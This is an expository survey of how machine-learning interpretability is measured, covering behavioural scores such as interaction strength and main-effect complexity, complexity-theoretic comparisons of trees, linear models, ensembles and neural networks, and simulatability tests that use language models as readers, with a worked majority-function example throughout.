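Two features interact if the model's function can't be written as the sum of one function that ignores the first feature and another that ignores the second. A feature's effect is monotone if increasing the feature never lowers the prediction, or never raises the prediction, whatever the other features are. A bank may require this of a credit model, so that a higher income never counts against an applicant. To penalise interactions among many features, Schneider and colleagues also treat interaction as transitive, so if A interacts with B and B with C, then A and C count as an interacting pair.

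All three definitions refer only to behaviour, but Schneider and colleagues mostly obtained the scores in other ways in their experiments. For tree-based models, a program read NF and NI from the splits. They considered tests of monotonicity too prone to error, so they counted a feature as monotone only if the training method forced it to be. A random forest therefore got an NNM of 1 even if some of its effects were monotone, while linear models always got 0 for NI and NNM.

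Their search method divides the features into groups. Features in the same group may interact and share a monotonicity constraint, but features in different groups may not interact. It then improves the groups and the other training settings by mutation and recombination, as in biological evolution. Schneider and colleagues used it to train XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, on 20 classification tasks, with ten runs per task. They compared the results with those of four other models: an ordinary XGBoost model, a random forest, an elastic net (a sparse linear model similar to the lasso) and an explainable boosting machine (an additive model with a limited number of interactions).

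The search often found a model that was at least as good as a competitor on accuracy and all three proportions, and better on at least one. This happened in 81% of runs against the random forest, 46% against the explainable boosting machine, 40% against ordinary XGBoost and 30% against the elastic net. The rule for monotonicity probably helped, since it gave three of the four competitors the worst possible score for every feature they used.

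The trade-offs are clearer in the task of predicting high-ozone days from 72 features. Accuracy here is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random high-ozone day above a random ordinary day. Ordinary XGBoost reached 0.915 with all the features and all possible interactions. The search found a model that reached 0.906 with 31 features and 15% of the pairwise interactions. Another reached 0.878 with no interactions and five features, one of them not constrained to be monotone. The elastic net reached 0.894 without interactions, but used 57 features.

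### The majority example and the choice of output

Suppose that the three features of the majority example are independent, that each is 1 half the time, and that the output is the final answer, 0 or 1. The average answer is 0.5. When x1 is 1, the answer is 1 unless x2 and x3 are both 0, so the average rises to 0.75. When x1 is 0, it falls to 0.25. Each main effect is therefore +0.25 or −0.25. Adding them to 0.5 gives the following:

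| Number of features equal to 1 | Sum of main effects and average | Correct answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The variance of the answers is 0.25, so IAS is 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25. The linear rule, the tree and the network all have this IAS, an NF of 3 and an MEC of 1.

The result changes if the program scores the number that each model computes before the final answer. For the linear rule, this number is x1 + x2 + x3, which has no interactions, so its IAS is 0. The interaction comes entirely from comparing the sum with 1.5. The tree has no earlier number, and the network's h1 − h2 already equals 0 or 1 on these inputs, so both keep an IAS of 0.25. Interaction strengths are therefore comparable across model families only if they are computed on the same kind of output. Schneider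 and colleagues' practical rules also change the scores. All three models have an NI of 1 and an NNM of 0 by their definitions, but the practical rules would give the linear rule 0 for both and an ordinary tree 1 for both.

The choice of output also matters in larger models. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, studied a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Mean dimension is the average number of features in an effect, weighted by the effect's share of the variance, so an additive function scores 1. The network computes a raw score for each of the ten digits and then converts the scores to probabilities. The raw scores had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92. The probabilities had mean dimensions between 2.83 and 36.12 when the pixel values came from images of a single digit. Someone who looked at the raw scores would conclude that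 pixels act mostly alone or in pairs, but someone who looked at the probabilities would infer much larger interactions.

Mean dimension also reflects the number of features in each interaction, which IAS does not. In the majority example, all the interaction is between three features, so the mean dimension is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. If the same quarter of the variance came from pairs, the mean dimension would be 1.25, but IAS would still be 0.25. Friedman's H-statistic, a common measure of interaction between two features, is 0 for every pair in the majority example because, after averaging over the third feature, the pair's joint effect equals the sum of its main effects. Schneider and colleagues' definition counts all three pairs as interacting. These measures therefore disagree about the same function even when they are applied to the same output.

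### Equal behaviour means equal scores

The main objection to behavioural measures is that they must give equal scores to any two models with the same behaviour, however differently the models are written. If someone added a thousand pairs of cancelling terms to the linear majority rule, it would be much harder to read, but its NF, IAS and MEC would not change. The support vector machine for wine quality is a less artificial example. It is written as a weighted sum of similarities to stored wines, but it has the same scores as a linear model with 11 features.

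The objection is strongest if interpretability means the ability to understand a model's structural and mechanistic workings, as *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* defines it. The paper also distinguishes access, the ability to query a model, from openness, the public availability of its parameters and code. Behavioural measures need only access. An engineer who has to find and correct a faulty weight also needs openness, and a low IAS doesn't show where that weight is.

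Two models with the same behaviour should get equal scores when readers see only plots of each feature's effect, because the plots will also be the same. Molnar and colleagues designed their measures for this use. If IAS is 0, the main-effect curves fully describe the model's predictions, and a low NF and MEC mean that there are few curves and their shapes are simple. Unlike parameter counts, behavioural scores also stay the same when someone rewrites a model without changing its behaviour.

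Molnar and colleagues simulated 500 cases with four features. They trained a linear model, a support vector machine and boosted trees on the data, and compared each feature's average effect with its effect on individual cases. The higher the IAS, the more the individual curves differed from the average, so plots of average effects are less reliable when IAS is high. For example, an average curve can be flat when a feature raises the prediction for half the cases and lowers it for the other half. Molnar and colleagues didn't test whether readers understand plots with a low MEC better than plots with a high one.

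*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) provides some evidence of how much accuracy a reader loses by relying on a model's explanations. It turns the explanations back into a predictor and compares that predictor's accuracy with the model's. The gap was small on the data sets studied. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model trained directly on the data, so using the black box with explanations preserved some accuracy with little downside. A small gap is encouraging for someone who wants to anticipate predictions on similar cases, but it is little evidence of whether an auditor could verify the model's calculation. The paper found that its measure was only weakly associated with measures of complexity, and it recommends using them together.

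### Correlated features

Behavioural scores depend on the inputs as well as the model. The calculation for the majority example assumed independent features. Suppose instead that all three features are 0 in 45% of cases and all three are 1 in another 45%, with the other six inputs equally common. The function is the same, and changing x1 alone still affects the answer only when x2 and x3 differ, but they now differ in only about 7% of cases. The ALE main effects become very small, and IAS rises from 0.25 to 0.66.

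This is misleading, because an additive function, 0.34 × (x1 + x2 + x3) plus a constant, leaves only 4% of the variation in the answers on this data unexplained. IAS is high because the ALE curves aren't designed to fit the predictions as closely as possible. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) makes the related criticism that the variances of ALE effects needn't add up to the variance of the function. IAS is therefore a ratio of errors, and it is a share of the variance only under favourable conditions, such as independent features.

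Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, use a ratio that avoids this problem. Their method fits a sum of main effects as closely as possible to the model's predictions, and the uninterpreted variation ratio is the share of the variation in those predictions that the sum misses. This is the 4% in the correlated version of the majority example. The method can also include interactions between pairs of features, in which case the ratio measures the variation that only larger interactions can explain. In the majority example with independent features, adding pairs leaves the ratio at 0.25 because the interaction involves all three features. A low ratio on correlated data describes the model only on the kinds of input in that data. If the features were no longer correlated, the additive summary would become much less accurate.

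Correlation between features can also lead a measure to rely on unrealistic cases. Partial dependence, an older method for drawing effect curves, sets one feature to a chosen value in every case and averages the predictions. With height and weight as features, it would include predictions for very tall people who weigh as little as a toddler. ALE mostly avoids such cases by taking small steps from observed values, but the test for NF doesn't, because it swaps in values from randomly chosen cases. The test can also miss features that matter. In the correlated majority example, about half of all tests with ten random cases would fail to detect that the model uses x1. With 500 cases, the test would almost never miss it.

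### Cost and images

The three measures of Molnar and colleagues require fairly little computation for ordinary tables of data. The computation for an ALE curve grows at most in proportion to the number of cases. For NF, testing 81 features on 500 cases each requires predictions for 40,500 altered cases. A complete decomposition soon requires much more computation as features are added, because the number of possible effects doubles with each one. The wine data, with 11 features, has 2,047 possible effects.

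The measures require more computation and are harder to interpret when the inputs are images. The digit network takes 784 pixels as input, and these can form more than 10²³⁶ different sets. Hoyt and Owen avoid estimating an effect for every set, since mean dimension requires only one quantity per pixel. Even so, their most efficient method evaluates the network about 785 million times for a sample of a million. Under some sampling schemes, the estimates for the digit 1 were 936 and 4,109, even though mean dimension can't exceed the number of pixels. The network's probability for that digit hardly varied under those schemes, so the calculation divided by a tiny variance.

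The calculation also assumes that the pixels are independent. Hoyt and Owen tried random noise and then drew each pixel's value separately from real images, but a picture made this way doesn't look like a handwritten digit. They say a way around the assumption would be valuable.

Even a perfect estimate of NF would give little information about such a network. It would probably show that the network uses most of the pixels that vary between images, and the same would be true of almost any other network for the task. A reader has no use for hundreds of curves that each show the effect of one pixel's brightness. People describe digits by their strokes and loops, which are not inputs to the model. Counting features makes sense when each feature is meaningful on its own, as alcohol content is for wine.

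### Flexibility and statistical complexity

The May 2026 score of Allerbo and Schön also applies across many families, but it isn't behavioural in the same sense. They distinguish model complexity, which limits the functions a model could represent, from function complexity, which describes the one function it learned. Their score measures the model, whereas NF, IAS and MEC concern the learned function. The model represents each input x by a list of numbers φ(x), and the similarity of two inputs is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The score is one minus the average squared similarity between pairs of inputs. If the lists all point in the same direction, the model has to treat all inputs alike and the score is 0. If they are at right angles, the prediction for one input doesn't restrict the others, and the score is 1.

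For a linear model with an intercept, φ(x) consists of the features and a constant 1. Over the eight inputs of the majority example, the average squared cosine between different inputs is 0.47, so the linear rule scores 0.53. Only two of the 28 pairs of inputs share a leaf in the tree, so the tree scores 1 − 2/28, or 0.93. The two models therefore score differently even though they behave identically. The linear rule would still score 0.53 if all three coefficients were set to zero, although it would then give the same answer to every input.

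The same difference appears with regularisation, a penalty that pulls a model towards simpler functions during training. Allerbo and Schön compare two smooth curves, one from a more flexible model with heavy regularisation and the other from a less flexible model with light regularisation. The first is more complex by their score but simpler by the effective number of parameters, a standard measure of function complexity. A reader who sees only the curves has no reason to care how flexible each model would have been without regularisation.

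For neural networks, φ(x) changes during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the score over the training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduced the error more. The hand-built majority network has no training steps to average over. Calculating φ(x) for large networks takes a lot of computation, although using a small sample of inputs reduces the amount.

Ustun and colleagues warn that a measure of complexity is not necessarily a measure of interpretability, though they accept that the two sometimes overlap, as with the number of nodes in a tree. Other complexity measures concern generalisation, or how well a model will predict new cases. One of their examples is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases for which a family of models can reproduce every possible assignment of yes-or-no answers. It is 4 for linear rules on three features, whether the coefficients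 are all 1 or have ten decimal places. They also mention the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which combine the number of parameters with how well the model fits the data. A model can improve on either criterion by fitting better, without becoming easier to read.

The warning applies to Allerbo and Schön's score too. In their experiments on small images, neural networks eventually became less complex by this measure as they gained hidden units. Allerbo and Schön suggest that larger networks can adapt to the data more easily without using a more complex model than necessary. That may help to explain why large networks predict well, but a person would still have more units to trace when following the calculation by hand.

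## Comparing families by how hard their predictions are to explain

Comparing families by counting parts requires a way to equate the parts of one family with those of another, and behavioural scores ignore a model's form. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed a comparison that uses both form and behaviour. It is based on an explanation query, a precise question about one prediction, such as which smallest set of features guarantees it. Although the answer depends only on the model's behaviour, how hard it is to find depends on the model's form. One family is more interpretable than another for a given query if the query is computationally easier to answer for its models.

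### Three explanation queries

Barceló and colleagues consider models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no answer. The minimum change is the smallest number of features whose values must change to flip the prediction, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The completion count is the number of ways to fill in the missing features of a partial input so that the model answers yes. If the missing features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, dividing this count by the total number of ways to fill them in gives the probability of a yes.

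For two inputs to the majority example, the first two queries have these answers:

| x1, x2, x3 | Prediction | Minimum change | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 (x1 or x2) | x1 and x2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 (any two features) | Any two features |

For the completion count, suppose we know only that x1 is 1. Three of the four possible completions give the answer 1, so the prediction stays the same with probability 0.75.

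The answers are the same for the linear rule, the tree and the network, and with three features a program can find them by trying all eight inputs. With 50 features there are more than a thousand trillion inputs, so the program needs a shortcut, and the available shortcuts depend on the form of the model.

In a linear rule, the program can rank the features by how strongly each supports the prediction. At (1, 1, 0), x1 and x2 each add 1 to the sum, while x3 adds nothing, and changing it could only raise the sum. Flipping x1 lowers the sum from 2 to 1, below the threshold of 1.5, so one change is enough to flip the prediction. Fixing x1 and x2 keeps the sum at 2 or more, so those two features are sufficient for the prediction.

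In a tree, the program can count how many features would have to change for the input to reach each leaf that gives the other answer. For (1, 1, 1), every leaf with the answer 0 is two changes away. To count completions, the program adds up how many inputs each leaf with the answer 1 covers. With x1 fixed at 1, one such leaf covers two inputs and another covers one, for a total of three.

### What counts as hard

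A problem is in P (polynomial time) if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. Here the input includes the whole model and the case to explain. Problems in P are roughly those a computer can solve efficiently.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check proof of a "yes". "Can five changes flip this prediction?" is usually such a question, because anyone who names the five changes can prove it by running the model once. Finding those changes may still take a very long search. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for all of them. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. The class coNP contains the questions for which a program can quickly check proof of a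 "no". "Do these features guarantee the prediction?" is such a question, because a single counterexample proves that the answer is "no".

Two other classes are probably harder still. A program solving a problem complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ would face a difficult search even if it could get instant answers to NP questions. The class #P consists of counting problems, where the program must find how many solutions exist, not just whether one exists.

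Barceló and colleagues call family A strictly more interpretable than family B for a query if the query for A lies in a complexity class K₁, the query for B is hard for a class K₂, and K₁ is strictly contained in K₂. Most of these strict containments are widely believed but unproven.

### Trees, linear models and networks

They applied the definition to three families. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. One example is the shortened majority tree, which has a single test of x3. A perceptron is a linear rule with a threshold, and a multilayer perceptron is a neural network, here with units that compute max(0, z).

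| Query | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Completion count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Diagrams are easier than networks for every query. Linear models are easier than networks for every query except the completion count, which is equally hard for both. This agrees with the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

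The smallest sufficient set is easier to find in a linear model than in a diagram, but completions are easier to count in a diagram. Finding the smallest set is hard even in an ordinary tree, because there can be exponentially many candidate sets and the tree has no overall ranking of features to guide the search. Counting is hard in a linear model because combinations of its weights can produce a very large number of different totals.

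The order of the families changes with the query, so this method can't produce a single ranking of the three. Complexity classes are not numbers, so one can't average a win on one query with a loss on another. Which family ranks highest depends on whether a user needs a guarantee for one decision or a probability, and the method offers no way to weigh those needs. Barceló and colleagues accept that the ranking depends on the chosen queries, and they describe finding a definition of interpretability without this dependence as a challenge for future research.

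The table also doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues separated them with a finer scale that treats the permitted number of changes as a small parameter. On that scale, and under a further unproved assumption, the minimum change is easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36. The result requires weights with few digits and separates only depths that are far apart.

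### Small changes to the query

A slight change to the query can also change the order of the families. A sufficient set of features is irreducible if removing any one feature makes it insufficient, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a model answers 1 if x1 is 1, or if x2 and x3 are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), both {x1} and {x2, x3} are irreducible, but only {x1} is the smallest. A program can find an irreducible set by starting with all the features and dropping each one whose removal leaves the set sufficient. This takes polynomial time for trees, so they lose their disadvantage against linear models when the query is for an irreducible set instead of the smallest one.

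This probably explains a disagreement in the literature. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) lists minimum sufficient sets as easy for decision trees, but Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one is NP-complete. The two claims are compatible if "minimum" in the survey refers to irreducible sets.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, also changed the query, asking for the smallest set of features that determines the prediction for every input, not just for one. In the majority example, this set contains all three features because each matters for some input. The query is in P for diagrams but coNP-complete for linear models, which reverses their order from the single-input query. It is also coNP-complete for neural networks, so linear models no longer have an advantage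 over networks.

The global query is easier for diagrams because only one irreducible set exists, so a program can drop unnecessary features in any order and still reach the smallest set. For a linear model, it may be hard to tell whether a feature is unnecessary. In the rule 10x1 + 10x2 + x3 > 15, x3 never affects the answer, because the other two features can't bring the total close enough to 15. With many features and irregular weights, the program may have to search through a huge number of totals to tell whether a feature ever affects the answer.

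The difficulty also depends on which inputs an explanation must cover. A guarantee that holds "whatever values the other features take" covers absurd cases, such as images that contain no digit when the model's job is to tell a 0 from a 1. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a second model that recognises realistic inputs, so that an explanation has to hold only for those. Telling realistic images from all others may require a neural network even when a small tree can tell the two digits apart. In that case, finding an irreducible sufficient set becomes NP-hard, although it was in P for the tree alone. The difficulty then comes mainly from the model of realistic inputs, which the label "decision tree" doesn't cover.

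### Ensembles

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un)Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared single models with ensembles that take a simple or weighted vote. They added a query for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over every possible order of revealing the features.

| Query | One tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Linear ensemble |
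|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completion count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The main theorem is that single trees are strictly more interpretable than tree ensembles for all five queries. Single linear models are strictly more interpretable than linear ensembles for only the first three. The other two, completion counts and Shapley values, are already so hard to compute for a single linear model that combining several doesn't change their complexity class.

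The gap reappears for these two queries if the weights are in unary notation, which represents the number 5 as five strokes. Large weights then make the model's description much longer, so an algorithm can take time proportional to the size of the weights and still count as polynomial. Counting is therefore easy when the weights are small whole numbers. The CHADS₂ stroke score, for example, has five features and a total between 0 and 6. A program can add one feature at a time, record how many combinations reach each total, and find that 27 of the 32 combinations score 2 or more. With long decimal weights, nearly every combination could have its own total, and the record could double in length with each feature. Linear ensembles remain #P-hard even with unary weights. Barceló and colleagues had already used the unary assumption to separate single linear models from networks, and they also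 showed that a program can quickly approximate the count for linear models.

Neural networks have no such gap for any of these queries, because a program can quickly rewrite an ensemble of networks as one larger network. The lack of a gap therefore means only that explaining a single network's predictions is already as hard as explaining an ensemble's.

The queries stay hard in the worst case even if every member of an ensemble has a fixed, small size. The number of members matters for trees but hardly at all for linear models. Two linear models are enough to make the minimum change query NP-complete, because one can rule out totals below a target while the other rules out totals above it, and together they check whether a weighted sum equals the target exactly. Deciding whether any selection of numbers adds up to an exact target is a standard NP-complete problem.

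With trees, a program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with ten leaves each have 1,000 combinations, while 100 such trees have 10¹⁰⁰. Four of the five queries are therefore in P when the number of trees is fixed. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient set, which is NP-hard even for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. The same might not be true for a person working by hand, since Slack and colleagues found that people made more mistakes on paths that required more operations.

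### Additive models

For additive models, these results can depend heavily on details that have little to do with the family. In *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), each feature contributes through a smooth curve, a small neural network or a set of boosted trees. To find the minimum change or the smallest sufficient set, a program needs the highest and lowest contributions each feature can make.

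If every feature has only a few possible values, the program can try them all, and both queries are in P whatever produces the contributions. If the features are continuous, or discrete with a very large range, the program can still quickly find the extremes of smooth curves. Finding the extremes of a neural network or boosted trees is hard even with a single input, so with these components the minimum change becomes NP-complete and the smallest sufficient set coNP-hard. Bassan and colleagues found no comparable effect of the input range for ordinary trees, tree ensembles or neural networks.

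Checking whether a feature is redundant reverses part of this pattern. For smooth curves, the check is in P when the inputs are continuous but coNP-complete when they are discrete. With discrete inputs, the program may have to search for a combination of the other features that brings the total close enough to the threshold for this feature to matter. With continuous inputs, the total can take every value between its extremes, so if both answers are possible, some combination comes close enough.

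For Shapley values, the threshold itself makes the calculation harder. If the output is the sum x1 + x2 + x3, each feature's Shapley value is its contribution minus its average contribution. At (1, 1, 0), with each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If the output is the majority answer, the values are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6, and calculating them requires the average answer for different sets of known features. Bassan and colleagues prove that the calculation is in P for additive regression with smooth curves, or with any components if each feature has few possible values. For classification, it is #P-complete in both cases.

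Bassan and colleagues' comparison of additive and non-additive models only partly supports the belief that additivity makes a model easier to explain. When features have few possible values, finding the smallest sufficient set is in P for additive networks but Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ordinary ones. Finding the minimum change and checking whether a set is sufficient are also easier for additive networks. With continuous or wide-ranging inputs, only finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for additive networks, and it is still coNP-hard. The researchers suggest grouping feature values into a few bins, or rounding the weights, to make exact explanations feasible. For example, grouping ages into five bands could move an additive network into an easier complexity class even if its printed form looked almost the same.

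### A family's worst case and a fitted model

A complexity class describes how the work grows as models get larger, so a single fitted model doesn't have one. A tree with 5 nodes and a tree with 5,000 belong to the same family, so they get the same classification. The method therefore can't replace a count of leaves or coefficients for choosing between two models from one family.

Worst-case results can even point the wrong way for particular models. Consider the majority of 21 features. An ordinary tree that stops as soon as the majority is settled has 705,432 leaves, and the standard way to count completions goes through those leaves. The linear rule has 21 equal weights, so a program can count completions with a few hundred additions. The completion count is nevertheless in P for trees and #P-complete for linear models. The tree's verdict allows time in proportion to a power of its own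 enormous size, while the linear verdict covers rules with far more awkward weights. (A diagram with rejoined branches would be much smaller than the tree.)

A program may still work well in practice when the problem it solves belongs to a hard complexity class. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) search for sparse linear explanations of a black box's predictions, much as LIME does. This problem is NP-hard, but on small and medium benchmarks their solver found the best solution and proved it was the best within seconds. On the largest benchmarks the solver could no longer prove this, but a faster approximate method still gave useful results.

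Some explanations are hard even to approximate in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues study the search for a counterfactual, a changed input that brings a model's output to a requested value. They score each candidate by how much it changes the input and how far the resulting output is from the requested value. For yes-or-no features, they prove that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within even an exponential factor of the best one. This holds for networks with one hidden layer, averages of trees and nearest-neighbour models.

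Even so, Artelt and colleagues argue that explanations that are hard to compute can still be useful, since approximate methods often produce good ones, and they call for more analysis of average cases. They also argue that worst-case results remain relevant because some applications may need exact explanations, which would limit the types of model an organisation could use. Comparing families by worst-case difficulty is probably most useful for these applications. For example, a bank that must promise every applicant the smallest change that would reverse a decision can calculate it reliably with a shallow tree but may not be able to with a large network. This difference matters much less to people who want a rough idea of the main reasons for a decision.

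An explanation can also be easy to compute but too long for a person to follow. In a linear model with 1,000 features, a program can immediately find a smallest sufficient set, but that set may contain 400 features, more than anyone can keep in mind. Koriche and colleagues observe that exact explanations often exceed human limits, citing psychological work suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting items. In their example, it takes six conditions to guarantee a loan approval, including income, debt and length of employment. Income and debt alone would be enough if the applicant accepted that 2% of similar people get a different decision.

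Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how far a formal definition of interpretability agrees with popular beliefs, and don't claim that the definition is the right one. They note that most definitions of interpretability refer to people. Agreement with popular beliefs is weak evidence for the definition, because the definition was meant to give those beliefs a firmer basis. Where the definition and the beliefs disagree, or where beliefs are divided, as they are about trees and linear models, only experiments with people could show whether the difficulty of computing an explanation matters to them.

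Allowing exceptions to shorten explanations also changes the comparison between families. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, consider sets of features that preserve a prediction with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Finding an irreducible set of this kind for one prediction is NP-hard even for decision trees. But if the probability is an average over the cases in a fixed data set, a program can find an irreducible set for the model as a whole in polynomial time for a tree, an ensemble or a neural network, so this query no longer separates trees from networks.

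## Testing whether a reader can predict the model

Worst-case results describe how much work a program needs to explain a prediction, but they don't involve a reader. A prediction test does. The experimenter shows a reader the model, or a description of it, asks how the model behaves, and scores the replies:

score = share of questions on which the reader's answer matches the model's behaviour

This formula doesn't refer to coefficients, leaves or hidden units, so the test applies to any model that someone can show to a reader. It measures simulatability directly, as the 1,000-person study by Slack and colleagues did. Many recent tests replace the people with language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions in prose. Using them costs so little that a researcher can score hundreds of models for simulatability.

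### The reader, the display and the questions

The score means little until the experimenter has specified who the reader is, what they see and which questions they must answer. A statistician and a nurse will get different scores on the same model, and so will two language models used as readers.

How well a reader predicts a model can depend as much on how the model is displayed as on the model itself. In the majority example, one could print the linear rule as an inequality, the tree as nested conditions, and the network as two formulas. One could also print the same sentence for all three, "answer 1 if at least two of the three features are 1". Any careful reader would predict all three models perfectly from that sentence, so the test would give them equal scores, even though the network's calculation would be just as hard to trace as before.

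*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared ways of presenting explanations for systems that answer questions about a passage. A language model had to predict how such a system would respond to altered questions. Showing the language model the most influential sentence of the passage in a fixed template noticeably improved its predictions. The predictions improved very little when another language model rewrote the most influential evidence as more fluent prose.

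The questions also favour some displays over others. A table listing all eight inputs and outputs of the majority function is ideal for someone who only has to look up answers, but less helpful for someone who has to say what the model does in general. Half of the eight outputs are 1, so a reader who sees nothing and guesses will be right about half the time. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) subtracts a baseline:

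gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also compares readers with and without an explanation, in order to isolate what the explanation contributes.

### Fit, print, ask, grade

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (May 2026), Singh, Tan and colleagues built a prediction test for any model that predicts numbers from tables. They wanted a measure that needs no human participants and, unlike tree depth or the number of coefficients, works across model families. Their agent interpretability score is the share of test questions that a language model answers correctly from the tested model's printed text alone.

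Each test has four steps. A program first generates synthetic data from a known function, such as y = 3x0 + 2x1 plus some noise, with a third feature that has no effect. It then fits a model to the data. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, gives

y = 2.98 × x0 + 1.97 × x1 + 0.03 × x2 + 0.01

Next, the program prints the fitted model and gives the text to a language model with a question, such as what the fitted model predicts when x0 is 2 and the other features are 0. The program then marks the answer right or wrong, allowing for some rounding error.

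In this example, the language model passed three of four tests. It failed to find the input that would produce a given output, even though the printed equation contains everything needed. With the other features at 0, an output of 6.5 requires x0 = 2.18, which can be found with a subtraction and a division. Singh and colleagues point out that a decision tree makes such questions easier, because its possible outputs are visible at the leaves.

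There are 200 tests in six categories. Singh and colleagues used 43 of them during development and held back 157 for a final check.

| Category | Typical question | Development | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which feature matters most? | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Point simulation | What is the prediction for this input? | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Sensitivity analysis | How does the prediction change if x1 rises by one? | 6 | 26 | 32 |
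| Counterfactual reasoning | Which value of x0 gives this prediction? | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Structural understanding | Can one compute a prediction in ten operations or fewer? | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Complex function simulation | What is the prediction when the data contain thresholds or interactions? | 10 | 27 | 37 |

The correct answers come from either the fitted model or the function that generated the data. When they come from the generating function, a model can get a lower score for fitting the data badly, even if its printout is clear. The score then measures both readability and fit.

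Success rates varied widely between similar-looking questions. On the held-back tests, averaged over all the models, the language model was right 90% of the time when predicting outputs with seven to nine active features, but only 29% of the time on linear data with two to four features. It named the irrelevant features in 87% of attempts at one development test, but identified a single feature with no effect in only 7% of attempts on the held-back tests. The second gap may be partly because many of the models had been tuned to the development tests. Still, the exact form of a question seems to affect the score at least as much as the number of features does.

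### Scores across families

Singh and colleagues used the score to guide an automated search for new kinds of model. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, repeatedly edited the code for a kind of model and measured its accuracy and agent interpretability score, trying to improve both. Nine runs produced 467 new kinds, which they compared with 16 existing ones.

Each model's rank is its position among all 483 models by prediction error, averaged over 65 data sets and divided by 483, so a lower rank means better predictions. The interpretability scores below come from the 157 held-back tests, with GPT-4o as the reader.

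| Model | Prediction rank | Agent interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary least squares, a plain linear model | Between 0.60 and 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Existing tree with eight leaves | Between 0.60 and 0.82 | 0.66 |
| HingeEBM, from the search | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Tree with four leaves, from the search | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, from the search | 0.36 | 0.80 |

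Among the existing models, those the language model could read predicted less well than those it had trouble reading. HingeEBM seems to avoid this trade-off, with accuracy close to TabPFN's and an interpretability score more than four times as high.

These scores are easier to compare than counts of leaves and coefficients, because every model is scored on the same questions in the same units. Small differences mean little, though, and HingeEBM's lead over ordinary least squares is only about three questions out of 157. Two models can also get the same total with different strengths. For example, a tree might do better than another model on inverse problems but worse on questions about the effect of a small change. Whether the two are equally interpretable then depends on how much each kind of question matters to the user, but the score gives every question the same weight.

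Reading the two columns together is also a problem because the accuracy figures come from models fitted to the 65 data sets, while the interpretability scores come from models fitted to the synthetic data. A method that produces a short equation on simple synthetic data may produce something much longer, or hide much more, on a difficult real data set. An analyst who has fitted HingeEBM to hospital records therefore can't assume that its score of 0.71 applies to the resulting model.

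### Changing the language model

Singh and colleagues checked whether the scores depended on GPT-4o by giving the development tests for 41 models to two other readers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 also received slightly different instructions. The correlation with GPT-4o's scores was 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the three readers ranked the models in broadly similar order.

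Two readers can give highly correlated scores that still differ in level. Scores were generally lower with GPT-5.4 and higher with Haiku. With GPT-5.4, TabPFN and the additive explainable boosting machine (EBM) both fell to about zero, although the EBM had scored 0.49 with GPT-4o on the held-back tests. HingeEBM scored 0.50. The smallest trees, however, scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o, so changing the reader can alter the comparison between model families.

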